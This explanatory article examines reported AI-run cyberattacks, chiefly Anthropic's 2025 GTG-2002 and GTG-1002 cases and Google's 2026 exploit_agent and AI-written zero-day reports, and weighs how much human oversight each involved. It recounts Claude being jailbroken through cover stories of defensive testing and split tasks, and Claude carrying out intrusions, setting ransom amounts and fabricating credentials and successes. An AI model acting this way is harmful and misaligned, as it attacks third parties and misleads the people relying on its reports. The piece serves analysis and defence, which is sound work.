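# Google's November 2026 report of a fully autonomous cyberattack, and the AI-run intrusions reported before it

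## The steps of an intrusion and the ways people take part in them

On 16 November 2026, Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had used an AI system, exploit_agent, to turn software patches into attacks with no person involved in the process. The finding appeared in Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), and Google called it a first. Nine months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found no report of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real-world cyberattack from end to end.

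*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) quotes Google's claim that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". This is narrower than a claim that the attack was automated "end to end". To judge it, a reader needs to know which steps make up an attack and what a person can do, or leave undone, at each one.

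### From building the tools to making money

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system, together with what the attacker does once inside. Many intruders get in through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. The code or procedure that makes use of the flaw is an exploit. An operation of this kind usually goes through these steps:

1. Building and configuring the tools. Somebody rents servers, installs software, obtains access to AI models and writes the settings.
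2. Choosing a goal and targets. The goal may be money, secrets or disruption, and the targets may be one ministry or every website that runs a certain program.
3. Finding a vulnerability in software that the targets use.
4. Writing an exploit for it, and testing whether the exploit works.
5. Using the exploit to get in. Attackers often leave behind a webshell, a small program on a web server through which they can return and give commands.
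6. Moving through the network. The first machine seldom holds what the attacker came for, so the attacker looks around, collects passwords and tries to gain the rights of an administrator.
7. Taking or destroying data.
8. Profiting. Criminals demand a ransom, or sell the data or the access. Some run AI models on the victim's cloud account, which has cost some companies more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. For a spy agency the information is the reward.

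Real operations skip steps and change their order. An attacker with a stolen password needs no exploit, and one who already knows of a flaw may then look for targets. For example, in a 2026 campaign against customers of PaperCut, an Australian maker of print management software, attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile target lists (Information Age, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026).

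### Zero-days and n-days

Suppose a company sells a catalogue program to 2,000 libraries, and a mistake in the login page lets strangers in without a password. In March an attacker notices the mistake. The company doesn't know about it and has no patch (a software update that repairs a vulnerability), so all 2,000 libraries are open to attack. The flaw is a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, who has had zero days to fix it. In May the company finds out, announces the flaw and releases a patch. The flaw is now an n-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed and patched but remains on systems that haven't been updated. The n stands for the number of days since disclosure. If 1,500 libraries update within a week, attackers can still break into the other 500.

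The patch cuts the number of possible victims, but it also makes the attacker's work easier. In March, finding the mistake meant searching the whole program. After the patch, anyone who can get both versions can compare them to see what changed. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that a patch is public at once but "only protects you once you've installed it". *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that GTIG believes attackers may do better by using language models on n-days than by hunting for zero-days, because a patched flaw comes with a finite amount of material to study.

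Well-funded attackers use n-days too. Lecigne (2024), in *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits*, described n-day exploits that attackers delivered through Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024. Google suspected that the attackers were APT29, a Russian state-backed group. Their exploits were the same as those of two commercial spyware firms, Intellexa and NSO.

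### AI agents and the frameworks around them

A language model on its own produces text that somebody has to act on. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The software around the model supplies the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model outputs the name of a tool and an input for it. The software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next action. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or something stops it.

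An agent framework is software that connects one or more AI agents to tools, memory and each other. Typically, one agent plans, another reads code and a third tests the second's output, while the framework stores the results and passes them along. Some frameworks are free to download. PentAGI, for example, is open-source software for penetration testing, in which an organisation allows testers to attack its systems to find weaknesses.

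Attackers automated parts of their work long before AI agents existed. A script can try ten thousand passwords with nobody at the keyboard. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) therefore separates automation from autonomy. It distinguishes the newer agents by their ability to reason about their approach and change strategy as they go, with little direct instruction. An unattended step matters more if it used to require a skilled person's judgement, as writing an exploit did, than if it was always mechanical.

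### Four roles for a person

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, lists scales that measure an agent's autonomy by its performance, by its role towards its user, or by the user's role towards it. Only the user's role bears directly on what people still did in an attack. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on the user's role and distinguishes five: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Public accounts of attacks rarely have enough detail to tell a collaborator from a consultant, so a coarser set of four roles fits them better. A quick way to tell the four apart is to ask what would happen if the person stopped responding.

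| Role | What the person does | If the person falls asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the step | Works at the keyboard, perhaps with advice from a model | The step does not happen |
| Approving the step | Looks at what the agent proposes and says yes or no | The agent waits |
| Watching, and able to stop it | Follows the agent's activity and can halt it | The step goes ahead, and nobody can halt it |
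| Only setting the system going | Configures and starts the system, then leaves | Nothing changes |

A person is "in the loop" if a step cannot happen until they direct or approve it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about how far defenders should automate their work, uses "on the loop" for a supervisor who can veto or halt the machine and "out of the loop" for people who learn of an action afterwards, if at all. These distinctions are older than AI agents. A scale by the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, reproduced in revised form by PetroWiki, an encyclopedia for petroleum engineers, separates a computer that acts if a person approves from one that acts unless a person disapproves.

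Sources define "fully autonomous" differently. Feng and colleagues use the term for an agent whose user can only observe it and shut it off in an emergency, while *Builder, Defender, Breaker* reserves "full autonomy" for work that no one supervises as it happens. The wider definition, which allows an observer, is more useful for attacks because outsiders can seldom find out whether anyone was watching. An operation is fully autonomous over a given stretch if no person directs or approves any step in it.

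Feng and colleagues worry about users who lose interest and approve whatever the agent proposes, and they point out that an agent that needs one simple approval to succeed is about as risky as one that needs none. A hacker who clicks "yes" forty times without reading formally approves each step but contributes very little. When a framework uses several agents, the approver may not be a person at all, because one agent can act as the user of another.

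Feng and colleagues also point out that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A builder can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run without asking. So when attackers leave an agent unattended, that is evidence of how much risk they were willing to take. The agent's ability can be judged only from its results.

### Autonomous over one stretch, human-run over another

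In the library example, a gang decides on a Monday to attack users of the catalogue program, sets up an agent framework and leaves it running. On Tuesday evening the company releases its patch. The framework compares the patched version with the old one, produces an exploit and runs it against every library it can reach. By morning it has access to twelve of them. On Wednesday a member of the gang reads the list, drops eleven small libraries and picks a university that keeps payment records. From then on people do the work, searching the university's network by hand, copying the records and writing the ransom demand.

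That attack was fully autonomous from the release of the patch to the break-in, and people ran the steps before and after that. Wednesday morning was a decision point, a moment when a person chooses whether and how the operation continues. A second gang might do the opposite: buy a stolen password, log in by hand and leave an agent to search the network overnight. "AI carried out the attack" would be a fair headline for either gang, but readers couldn't tell from it that the two had automated different steps.

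Researchers have long considered automation function by function. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed that designers can automate four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* considers autonomy separately for each action. For example, it calls whether a security tester should be autonomous "the wrong question", because the answer should be different for running exploits against an isolated copy of a system than for running them against a live one.

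The same paper suggests why some steps are easier to hand over. It favours more autonomy where an independent check exists, and it argues that no such check can decide what a system ought to do in the first place. The argument is about defenders, but it applies fairly well to attackers. Software can find out whether an exploit works by trying it. But whether a university is a better victim than a village library depends on what the gang wants, and someone in the gang has to decide that, even if only by configuring the software beforehand.

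The number of steps in an attack also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed the limits of autonomous attacks, as of February, to long sequences of steps, in which AI systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors unless a person helped. Each added step is another chance for such errors to end the attack, so an assessment of any "autonomous" attack should consider how many steps the agents completed between human interventions. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age that in Google's November case the agents found the vulnerability, wrote the exploit and used it to gain access without human intervention.

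### What investigators can see of the people

Hardly anyone outside a gang sees a whole operation. Public reports rely mainly on four kinds of evidence and often combine them. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of May 2026 drew on casework from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, on Gemini, Google's AI model, and on the group's own research.

When attackers use a commercial model, the company that runs it can have a record of what they typed, what the model answered and when. These records are the best evidence of whether a person approved the agent's actions, because an investigator can read and count the agent's proposals and the person's replies. But Google Threat Intelligence Group has observed attackers posing as students to get past a model's safeguards, so the records may not reliably show who is typing. They also cover only the company's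 own service. The builders of exploit_agent had connected it to several commercial models and to others on local machines, Riley reports, so no single provider would have had the full exchange. A provider also cannot always tell what happened at the victim's end, because a model's statement that it has entered a network may be false.

Incident responders, the specialists a victim calls in after a break-in, can often work out from logs and leftover files which machines the attacker touched, in what order and how fast. Varied commands that follow one another within seconds, hour after hour, point to an agent. A person's approval is much harder to detect, because a gap of twenty minutes might be someone thinking it over or a slow model. The traces also begin when the attacker arrives, so they contain little about who chose the victim or built the tools.

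A decoy system, or honeypot, is a computer that researchers put online for attackers to find. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, and the researchers can record everything from the first contact. They can also plant text that a language model would act on and a person would ignore, which helps to tell AI agents from people. But decoys mostly attract attackers who scan the internet for any open system, and a gang that chooses specific victims may never find one. Attackers who do break in find nothing worth stealing, so researchers learn little about how they would sell data or negotiate a ransom.

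Attackers sometimes carelessly leave a staging server, the computer on which they keep tools and stolen data, open to anyone who finds it. Google found exploit_agent on such a server. These servers usually give outsiders their closest view of how attackers built and configured a system, and the settings show which steps the attackers meant to run without approval. The settings can also contain signs of human involvement, such as a comment in Russian in exploit_agent's configuration file that reminded the user to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". But the contents of a server cannot establish whether anyone was watching the system while it ran. The stolen data on this server is weaker evidence of what exploit_agent achieved than it appears, because the server also held ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, any of which might have helped to obtain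 the data. Matthews notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked.

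## Anthropic's 2025 reports: AI carries out the intrusion and people approve the main steps

In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, published accounts of two operations in which attackers used Claude to break into real organisations. Anthropic based both accounts on its own records of what the attackers asked for and what Claude did.

### A criminal and a coding tool

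Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published in August, described a criminal who stole data and demanded money to keep it private, in an operation Anthropic calls GTG-2002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's label for attackers who misuse AI, and is unrelated to Google's GTIG.) The criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers that writes code and runs commands. In one month the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and more in a few cases.

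The criminal supplied the aim and a file of standing instructions that Claude Code consulted throughout. The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, a list of preferred methods and rules for ranking targets. Claude Code did much of the hands-on work, including scanning thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, collecting passwords inside networks, disguising malicious programs as Microsoft tools, and copying and sorting the victims' files. It also made decisions that one might expect the criminal to make. Anthropic found that it chose which data to take, worked out ransom amounts from the victims' financial records and wrote the ransom notes. For each victim, it drew up ways to make money, such as extorting the organisation, selling its data or blackmailing individuals named in the files.

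Jacob Klein, head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But in November, Anthropic wrote that people had "remained very much in the loop" in the same operation. Both descriptions can be true, because Claude took part in every step while a person kept telling it what to do next. In a simulated session summary that Anthropic published, for example, the user asks Claude Code to repair an attack tool, find the financial systems and locate citizens' records, and drops several companies to concentrate on a government financial institution.

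In another simulated summary, the user has turned off Claude Code's requests for confirmation. If the real criminal did the same, they still directed the operation through successive requests but did not approve individual commands, so counting approvals would miss most of their contribution. Anthropic did not report how many hours the criminal worked or how many decisions they made, which makes GTG-2002 useful mainly as a comparison for the more detailed case that followed.

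### An espionage campaign with about thirty targets

The group in that case was GTG-1002, which Anthropic believes with high confidence worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic published its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, on 13 November 2025. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* put the number at four. In a shorter summary with the same title, Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention".

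Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who runs the company's Frontier Red Team, a group that studies dangerous uses of AI models, testified about it under oath to Congress that December. According to the hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026), the company detected the campaign within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity. An automated system flagged the activity, and people then investigated. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

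Claude's training should have led it to refuse this work. The operators got around that by posing as employees of legitimate cybersecurity firms and telling Claude that it was helping with defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as scanning a network for weaknesses, which honest testers also do. Graham testified that the group spread these tasks over many accounts, each running separate instances of the model, and hid where its traffic came from.

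The attackers had built an agent framework around Claude Code. It divided each intrusion into jobs, such as testing a password or extracting data, assigned them to Claude agents, and tracked the intrusion's progress. The agents could use ordinary security-testing programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein said people had to put all this together, and that doing so was "the hardest part of this entire system".

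Anthropic bases its case for Chinese involvement on the network the group used to disguise itself, its choice of targets and its working habits. The operators worked from nine to six with lunch breaks, and took weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Klein told CyberScoop that he had further evidence he could not disclose. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to The New York Times, as cited in *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the technology company Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose maker was likely to notice, and suggested that the group wanted publicity. Graham told Congress that the attackers used an American model because American models were the best available.

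### The six phases

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases. In the first, people did nearly everything, including choosing the target organisations, building the framework and talking Claude into cooperating. After that, Klein told CyberScoop, an operator starting on a new victim "would put in a target" and click a button.

In the second phase Claude surveyed the target, using a web browser and other tools to list its systems, examine how users logged in and note possible weak points. It did this for several targets at once and kept a separate record for each. At one organisation the group broke into, Claude also mapped the internal network and identified databases and other valuable systems. The operators gave hardly any guidance during a survey but saw the results at the end. According to Klein, Claude did not test for weaknesses until a person had reviewed its list.

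The third phase was the search for a vulnerability and a way to exploit it. In Anthropic's worked example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests on the outsider's behalf, often to internal systems that the outsider cannot reach directly. Claude researched the flaw, wrote an exploit, tested it and reported the results. The operator read the report and approved the attack, and Claude then used the exploit to get in and started to explore. Claude's work in this phase took one to four hours, and the operator's took two to ten minutes. Anthropic's table lists the test before the approval, so Claude had apparently tried out the flaw on the victim's server before the operator approved the attack.

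With that permission, Claude began the fourth phase, collecting credentials (passwords, keys and certificates) and using them to move through the network. It extracted credentials from configuration files and internal services, tried them on one system after another and worked out which systems each one opened. The operators reviewed what Claude had collected and decided whether it could enter particularly sensitive systems.

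Anthropic saw Claude act most autonomously in the fifth phase, data collection. In its second worked example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure and copied account details and scrambled versions of the users' passwords. It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new account that the attackers could use to return. Then it sorted the copied data by its value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary. This took Claude two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reading the findings and approving what to take.

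Anthropic's table also lists a download of the results before that final approval, but does not make clear where the copy went. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) later wrote in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that Claude gathered and compressed tens of thousands of a victim's internal records, and that a person directed the transfer to the attackers' own machine. They took this as a sign that the operator had kept control of the most consequential decisions.

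The sixth phase, documentation, ran alongside the others. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack, so an operator could resume after a break or hand over to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If those teams worked without Claude, none of Anthropic's figures include their work.

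### What each approval allowed

Anthropic's summary put human involvement at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" without listing them. The full report names three: whether to go from surveying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to move through the network, and which data to take and keep. Choosing the target would make a fourth. CyberScoop counted at least four places in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or sent it back for more work.

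The figure of four to six human interventions per campaign seems to apply to each target, because in the full report operators begin a campaign by entering a target, and Claude keeps separate records for each active campaign. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that people intervened four to six times "during the entire campaign", as if that covered all 30 targets. If all 30 intrusions had gone through every phase, people would have made between 120 and 180 decisions. The real number was probably lower, since most attempts failed and a failed attempt needs no decision about data, but it was still far more than six.

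The approval to attack allowed Claude to enter a network and explore it. It is less clear what the approval of credentials covered. In one passage of the full report, people authorise Claude's use of stolen credentials before it moves through the network at all. In the detailed account of the fourth phase, Claude tests the credentials widely on its own and people intervene only over sensitive systems. If the detailed account is right, Claude could go through most of a victim's network without asking again. The approval of data theft was more restrictive, because people gave it after Claude had searched and sorted the data, and it determined what was taken.

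After each approval, the AI worked for hours without supervision. It could have finished surveying a network without the operator, but the intrusion would then have stopped until the operator approved the next step. GTG-1002 was close to fully autonomous within a phase, such as the survey of one network or the search of one database. It was not autonomous from the choice of a target to the theft of data, because a person had to approve the main steps, including using a discovered vulnerability to break in.

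### Where the 80 to 90% came from

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It based the estimate on the speed, number and pattern of requests. Tactical work means hands-on tasks such as scanning, writing exploits and sorting files, not choosing targets or deciding whether to proceed. At its busiest, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody can read and approve several proposals a second, so this is strong evidence that Claude worked unattended for long periods. Anthropic also noticed that Claude received far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

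None of this yields a percentage by itself, and Anthropic did not publish its calculation. The company also described the share in different ways. The full report gives it as a share of tactical work. Graham told Congress in his written statement that Claude had automated 80 to 90% of the campaign's tasks, and in his opening remarks that it had automated the same share of the work that "previously required humans to do". These shares could be quite different, because one scan may involve a thousand requests but count as a single task, and a task that takes software a minute might have taken a person a day. A share of actions is also a poor guide to who made the important decisions.

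The two worked examples allow a rough check of the overall estimate that people did 10 to 20% of the work. In the first, the operator spent two minutes for one hour of Claude's work, or ten minutes for four hours, which is 3 to 4% of the total time. In the database example, the operator's share is 4 to 5%. Both shares are well below the overall estimate, so it presumably includes human work that the examples leave out, such as preparing each campaign and checking results. Anthropic did not explain whether it also includes building the framework.

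Graham also gave members of the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human manager. This estimate is no more precise than the percentage, but it is easier to interpret because it compares the campaign with the staff the attackers would otherwise have had to pay.

### Invented credentials and other limits

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Anthropic found that Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Graham testified that it also claimed successes it had not achieved. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic called this "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

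Some of these errors are much easier to catch automatically than others. A program can test whether a password works. It is harder to automate recognising that a supposedly secret document is already on the victim's public website, or that a genuine secret is of no interest to the people who ordered the operation. Misjudged discoveries were therefore a stronger reason to keep a person involved than invented credentials were. Invented credentials alone would probably not have forced the attackers to do so, since a better framework could have filtered out many of them.

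Anthropic's account of careful checking is also hard to reconcile with its figures for human time. Two minutes is enough to read a summary and approve it, but hardly enough to verify the evidence behind it. The operators may have done their checking outside Claude, where Anthropic could not see it, or they may have checked less than they should have. Anthropic published no error rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how much work the mistakes caused.

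Graham also told members of the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign used no attack technique new to security specialists and still needed an operator's approval to progress. He said that the models "still requested approval", which leaves open whether Claude could have continued without it. Klein describes Claude sending its list back and waiting, which fits a stop that the attackers had built in. If so, the approvals are evidence of how much these attackers chose to delegate in September 2025, and Claude may have been capable of more. But most of the intrusions failed even with people reviewing the work, so there is little reason to think that the campaign would have gone well without them.

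### The objections of late 2025

Security specialists criticised the November report within days, most often because they could not check it. Reports of this kind usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for on their own networks, but Anthropic published none. CyberScoop quoted the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who wrote, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security specialist called djnn said that Anthropic had not identified the tools the attackers used or the information they took. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with an October report in which the security firm Volexity provided indicators for another group of hackers it believed were using language models.

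Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. That may have helped the recipients, but it didn't help readers verify the story. Anthropic has since become more open. Guru and colleagues added technical detail about GTG-1002 in June 2026, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, included indicators with its cases. The campaign also has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. But that entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, relies on Anthropic's own report for the techniques it lists, so it is a sign of acceptance but not independent confirmation. The objection still largely holds for GTG-1002.

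Critics also distrusted Anthropic as a source. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the security researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models itself, so LeCun also had an interest in the matter. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had claimed that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities, then backed down after an outside researcher showed that the model had apparently invented both a bug and its fix.

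The suspicion was reasonable, because a report that Claude can do the work of ten hackers advertises Claude, and Graham used his testimony to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy Anthropic already favoured. But Anthropic also admitted in the report that a simple lie had fooled Claude, that Claude had fabricated results, and that the spies had got their campaign under way before Anthropic noticed, all of which made the product look worse. Google, a competitor, has since published its own cases of attackers using AI agents. Those cases cannot confirm the details of this campaign, but they make it harder to dismiss the whole idea as Anthropic's marketing.

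A third group of critics thought nothing important had happened. Beaumont noted that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", and researchers interviewed by Ars Technica and The Guardian doubted that agents could perform many-step tasks unaided or that they worked better than decades-old hacking tools. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, argued in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing scripts could be similarly efficient.

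Anthropic had itself written in the report that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs and that their own contribution was to connect them. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed that the attacks were "trivial" and told Live Science that the alarming part was how far the AI had organised them itself. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) later supported this by comparing 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious activity. GTG-1002 had used 30 of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, and dozens of attackers whom Anthropic rated a medium risk had each used about as many. GTG-1002 differed from them in its software, which linked one stage of an attack to the next with little human input.

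Of all the objections, the doubt about what agents could do has held up worst. There was already evidence against it in December 2025, when Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, told the same congressional hearing about a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten human participants in a test on a live network. By September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors" it investigated, with people still setting targets and reviewing what to steal. In the case Google reported in November, agents went from vulnerability to break-in without the human approval that GTG-1002's operators had required.

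The doubts about the percentage are harder to settle. Mitrokotsa found 90% hard to believe, given how much correction Claude needed, and described the campaign as "a hybrid model". Seun Ajao, a data scientist at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many details of the account plausible but thought it was probably overstated. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward, but pointed out that outsiders did not know "how often humans had to intervene" or which tasks ordinary tools could have done.

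Anthropic originally wrote in its summary that the AI made thousands of requests per second. On 14 November it made its one correction, changing this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is far lower, but this barely affects the argument about autonomy, since a person cannot approve even three actions a second. Lee still repeated the original figure in his account of the December hearing. VentureBeat cited the full report for the claim that such campaigns had traditionally needed "10-15 skilled operators", but that claim does not appear in the report.

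The 80 to 90% figure and the evidence for it have not changed. Later cases make it more believable that an agent could do that much of the work, but they cannot establish that Claude did so in September 2025. Someone outside Anthropic would have to examine the records to establish that.

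## Google's May 2026 report: criminals use AI to find a zero-day and write the exploit

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. Google had to judge AI's role by examining the exploit, whereas Anthropic, reporting on GTG-1002 six months earlier, could consult its own records. Google published no exchange between the criminals and a model, so outsiders have to rely on its description of the exploit.

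### A planned mass attack

The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication on a popular open-source, web-based tool for managing computer systems. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, "prominent cyber crime threat actors" had partnered and were planning to use the exploit on a mass scale.

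Google did not name the tool, the criminals or the AI model. It also did not say how it came across the exploit, according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*. The New York Times' *Google Says Criminal Hackers Used A.I. to Find a Major Software Flaw* dates the discovery only to "the past few months". Accounts differ on how many groups took part. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) describes several, while CyberScoop describes one, which John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, said had a "strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". Google saw no evidence of a link to a hostile government, according to O'Brien's Associated Press story *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (2026).

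The plan was typical of how criminals use zero-days. A spy can exploit a flaw quietly for months, but an extortionist has to contact the victims, and once they start investigating, the software's maker is likely to learn of the flaw and patch it. Hultquist therefore considers rapid deployment the criminals' best option, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). He also told O'Brien that AI would be "a huge advantage" to criminals because they could move faster. He may well be right, but Google did not publish how long these criminals took to find the flaw or write the exploit, so this case doesn't show that AI made them faster.

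Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker patched it. Google also notified law enforcement. O'Brien reported that Google had disrupted the operation before any damage occurred, but Google was more cautious. In both the full report and a short announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, it wrote only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack.

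The criminals' own mistakes may also have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in their implementation had probably interfered with successful use. If so, the operation might have failed, or at least started badly, even if Google hadn't intervened. Knowing what the errors were would help in judging the model, which wrote the script but may have had no part in setting up the attack.

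### A trusted exception

The flaw was a logic error. The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the program, assuming that certain logins could be trusted. This exception contradicted the program's rule about two-factor authentication. Google gave no further details, so the example that follows is invented.

Suppose a tool asks every user for a password and then a code. The developer wants a backup program to log in at night, when nobody is there to type a code, so they add a line that skips the code for any login labelled as a backup. They assume only the backup program will use that label. If anyone can use it, a stranger with a stolen password can skip the code too. Each line does what the developer intended, so the mistake becomes obvious only to someone who reads the rule and the exception together and asks whether the developer's assumption is true.

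Like the stranger in the example, the criminals still needed the password, because their exploit removed only the second check. This made the flaw less serious than one that lets anyone in. It also made a mass attack harder, because they needed working login details for every system they wanted to enter.

Programmers have long used automated tools to look for vulnerabilities, but Google Threat Intelligence Group argues that the usual ones are badly suited to errors like this. A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly with random or malformed input and records what makes it crash. In the backup example nothing crashes, and the stranger's login succeeds normally. A static analyser examines code without running it, and typically looks for dangerous patterns, such as text from a stranger reaching a sensitive command unchecked. An exception for backups is not a dangerous pattern in itself, since many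 programs contain harmless exceptions.

Recognising the error requires knowing who is supposed to have access. A language model can often infer this from the names, comments and surrounding code, then compare it with what the program does. GTIG calls this "effectively reading the developer's intent". It adds that leading models still struggle with the complicated access rules of large enterprises, so their advantage over scanners is greatest where the rule and its exception are fairly simple.

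Google Threat Intelligence Group observed some attackers experimenting with an add-on for Claude based on more than 85,000 real vulnerabilities that the Chinese platform WooYun collected from 2010 to 2016. The add-on steers the model towards logic flaws it might otherwise overlook. People found and wrote up those vulnerabilities, so a discovery that a model appears to make alone can draw on a good deal of human expertise.

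By May 2026, AI models were known to be capable of finding zero-days. Big Sleep, an AI agent that Google built to find them, had found one in late 2024, according to CyberScoop. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands, many of them decades old, The New York Times reported. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that by that autumn AI was measurably changing the types of flaws being discovered. It is therefore plausible that a model also found the criminals' zero-day. But people find logic errors by reading code too, so the type of flaw is only weak evidence that a model found it.

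### Who wrote the script, and who found the flaw

Google Threat Intelligence Group based its case for AI's involvement on the exploit's structure and content. The Python script had many docstrings, notes that explain what each part of the code does, and they read like teaching material. Language models often write such explanations without being asked, but criminals writing a tool for themselves have little reason to.

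The script also included a severity score for the vulnerability under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. A score usually appears when somebody discloses a flaw, but nobody had disclosed this one. GTIG concluded that a model had hallucinated, or made up, the score.

Finally, GTIG noted the script's textbook formatting, including detailed help menus and a neat section of code for colouring on-screen text. This is the weakest clue, because models learned tidy formatting from human programmers, many of whom still write that way. The invented score is harder to explain without a model. A person could have worked out a score, perhaps to impress partners, but it would be odd to put one in a private attack tool.

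Insurance Business' *Google warns* called these features "unmistakable hallmarks" of AI-generated code. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that it can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a piece of code, but that this evidence was "the closest thing yet to a fingerprint at the crime scene". Hultquist told the newspaper that Google had other indicators that AI wrote the code, but declined to discuss them. Even without those, the clues together are strong evidence that a model wrote at least much of the script.

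It makes a much weaker case that a model found the flaw. The tool was open-source, so anybody could read its code. If one of the criminals had noticed the exception and asked a model to write a script that used it, the script could have had the same notes, invented score and formatting. The undisclosed indicators may not help much either, since Hultquist described them as evidence of who wrote the code.

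GTIG nevertheless expressed high confidence that the criminals had used a model "to support the discovery and weaponization of this vulnerability", meaning to help find the flaw and turn it into a usable exploit. On the day of publication, both The New York Times and Pan (2026), in *Google*, quoted a version of the sentence in which Google had high confidence that the criminals "likely leveraged" a model. The version now on Google's website omits "likely". That makes the claim firmer, but the evidence given beside it still concerns the script.

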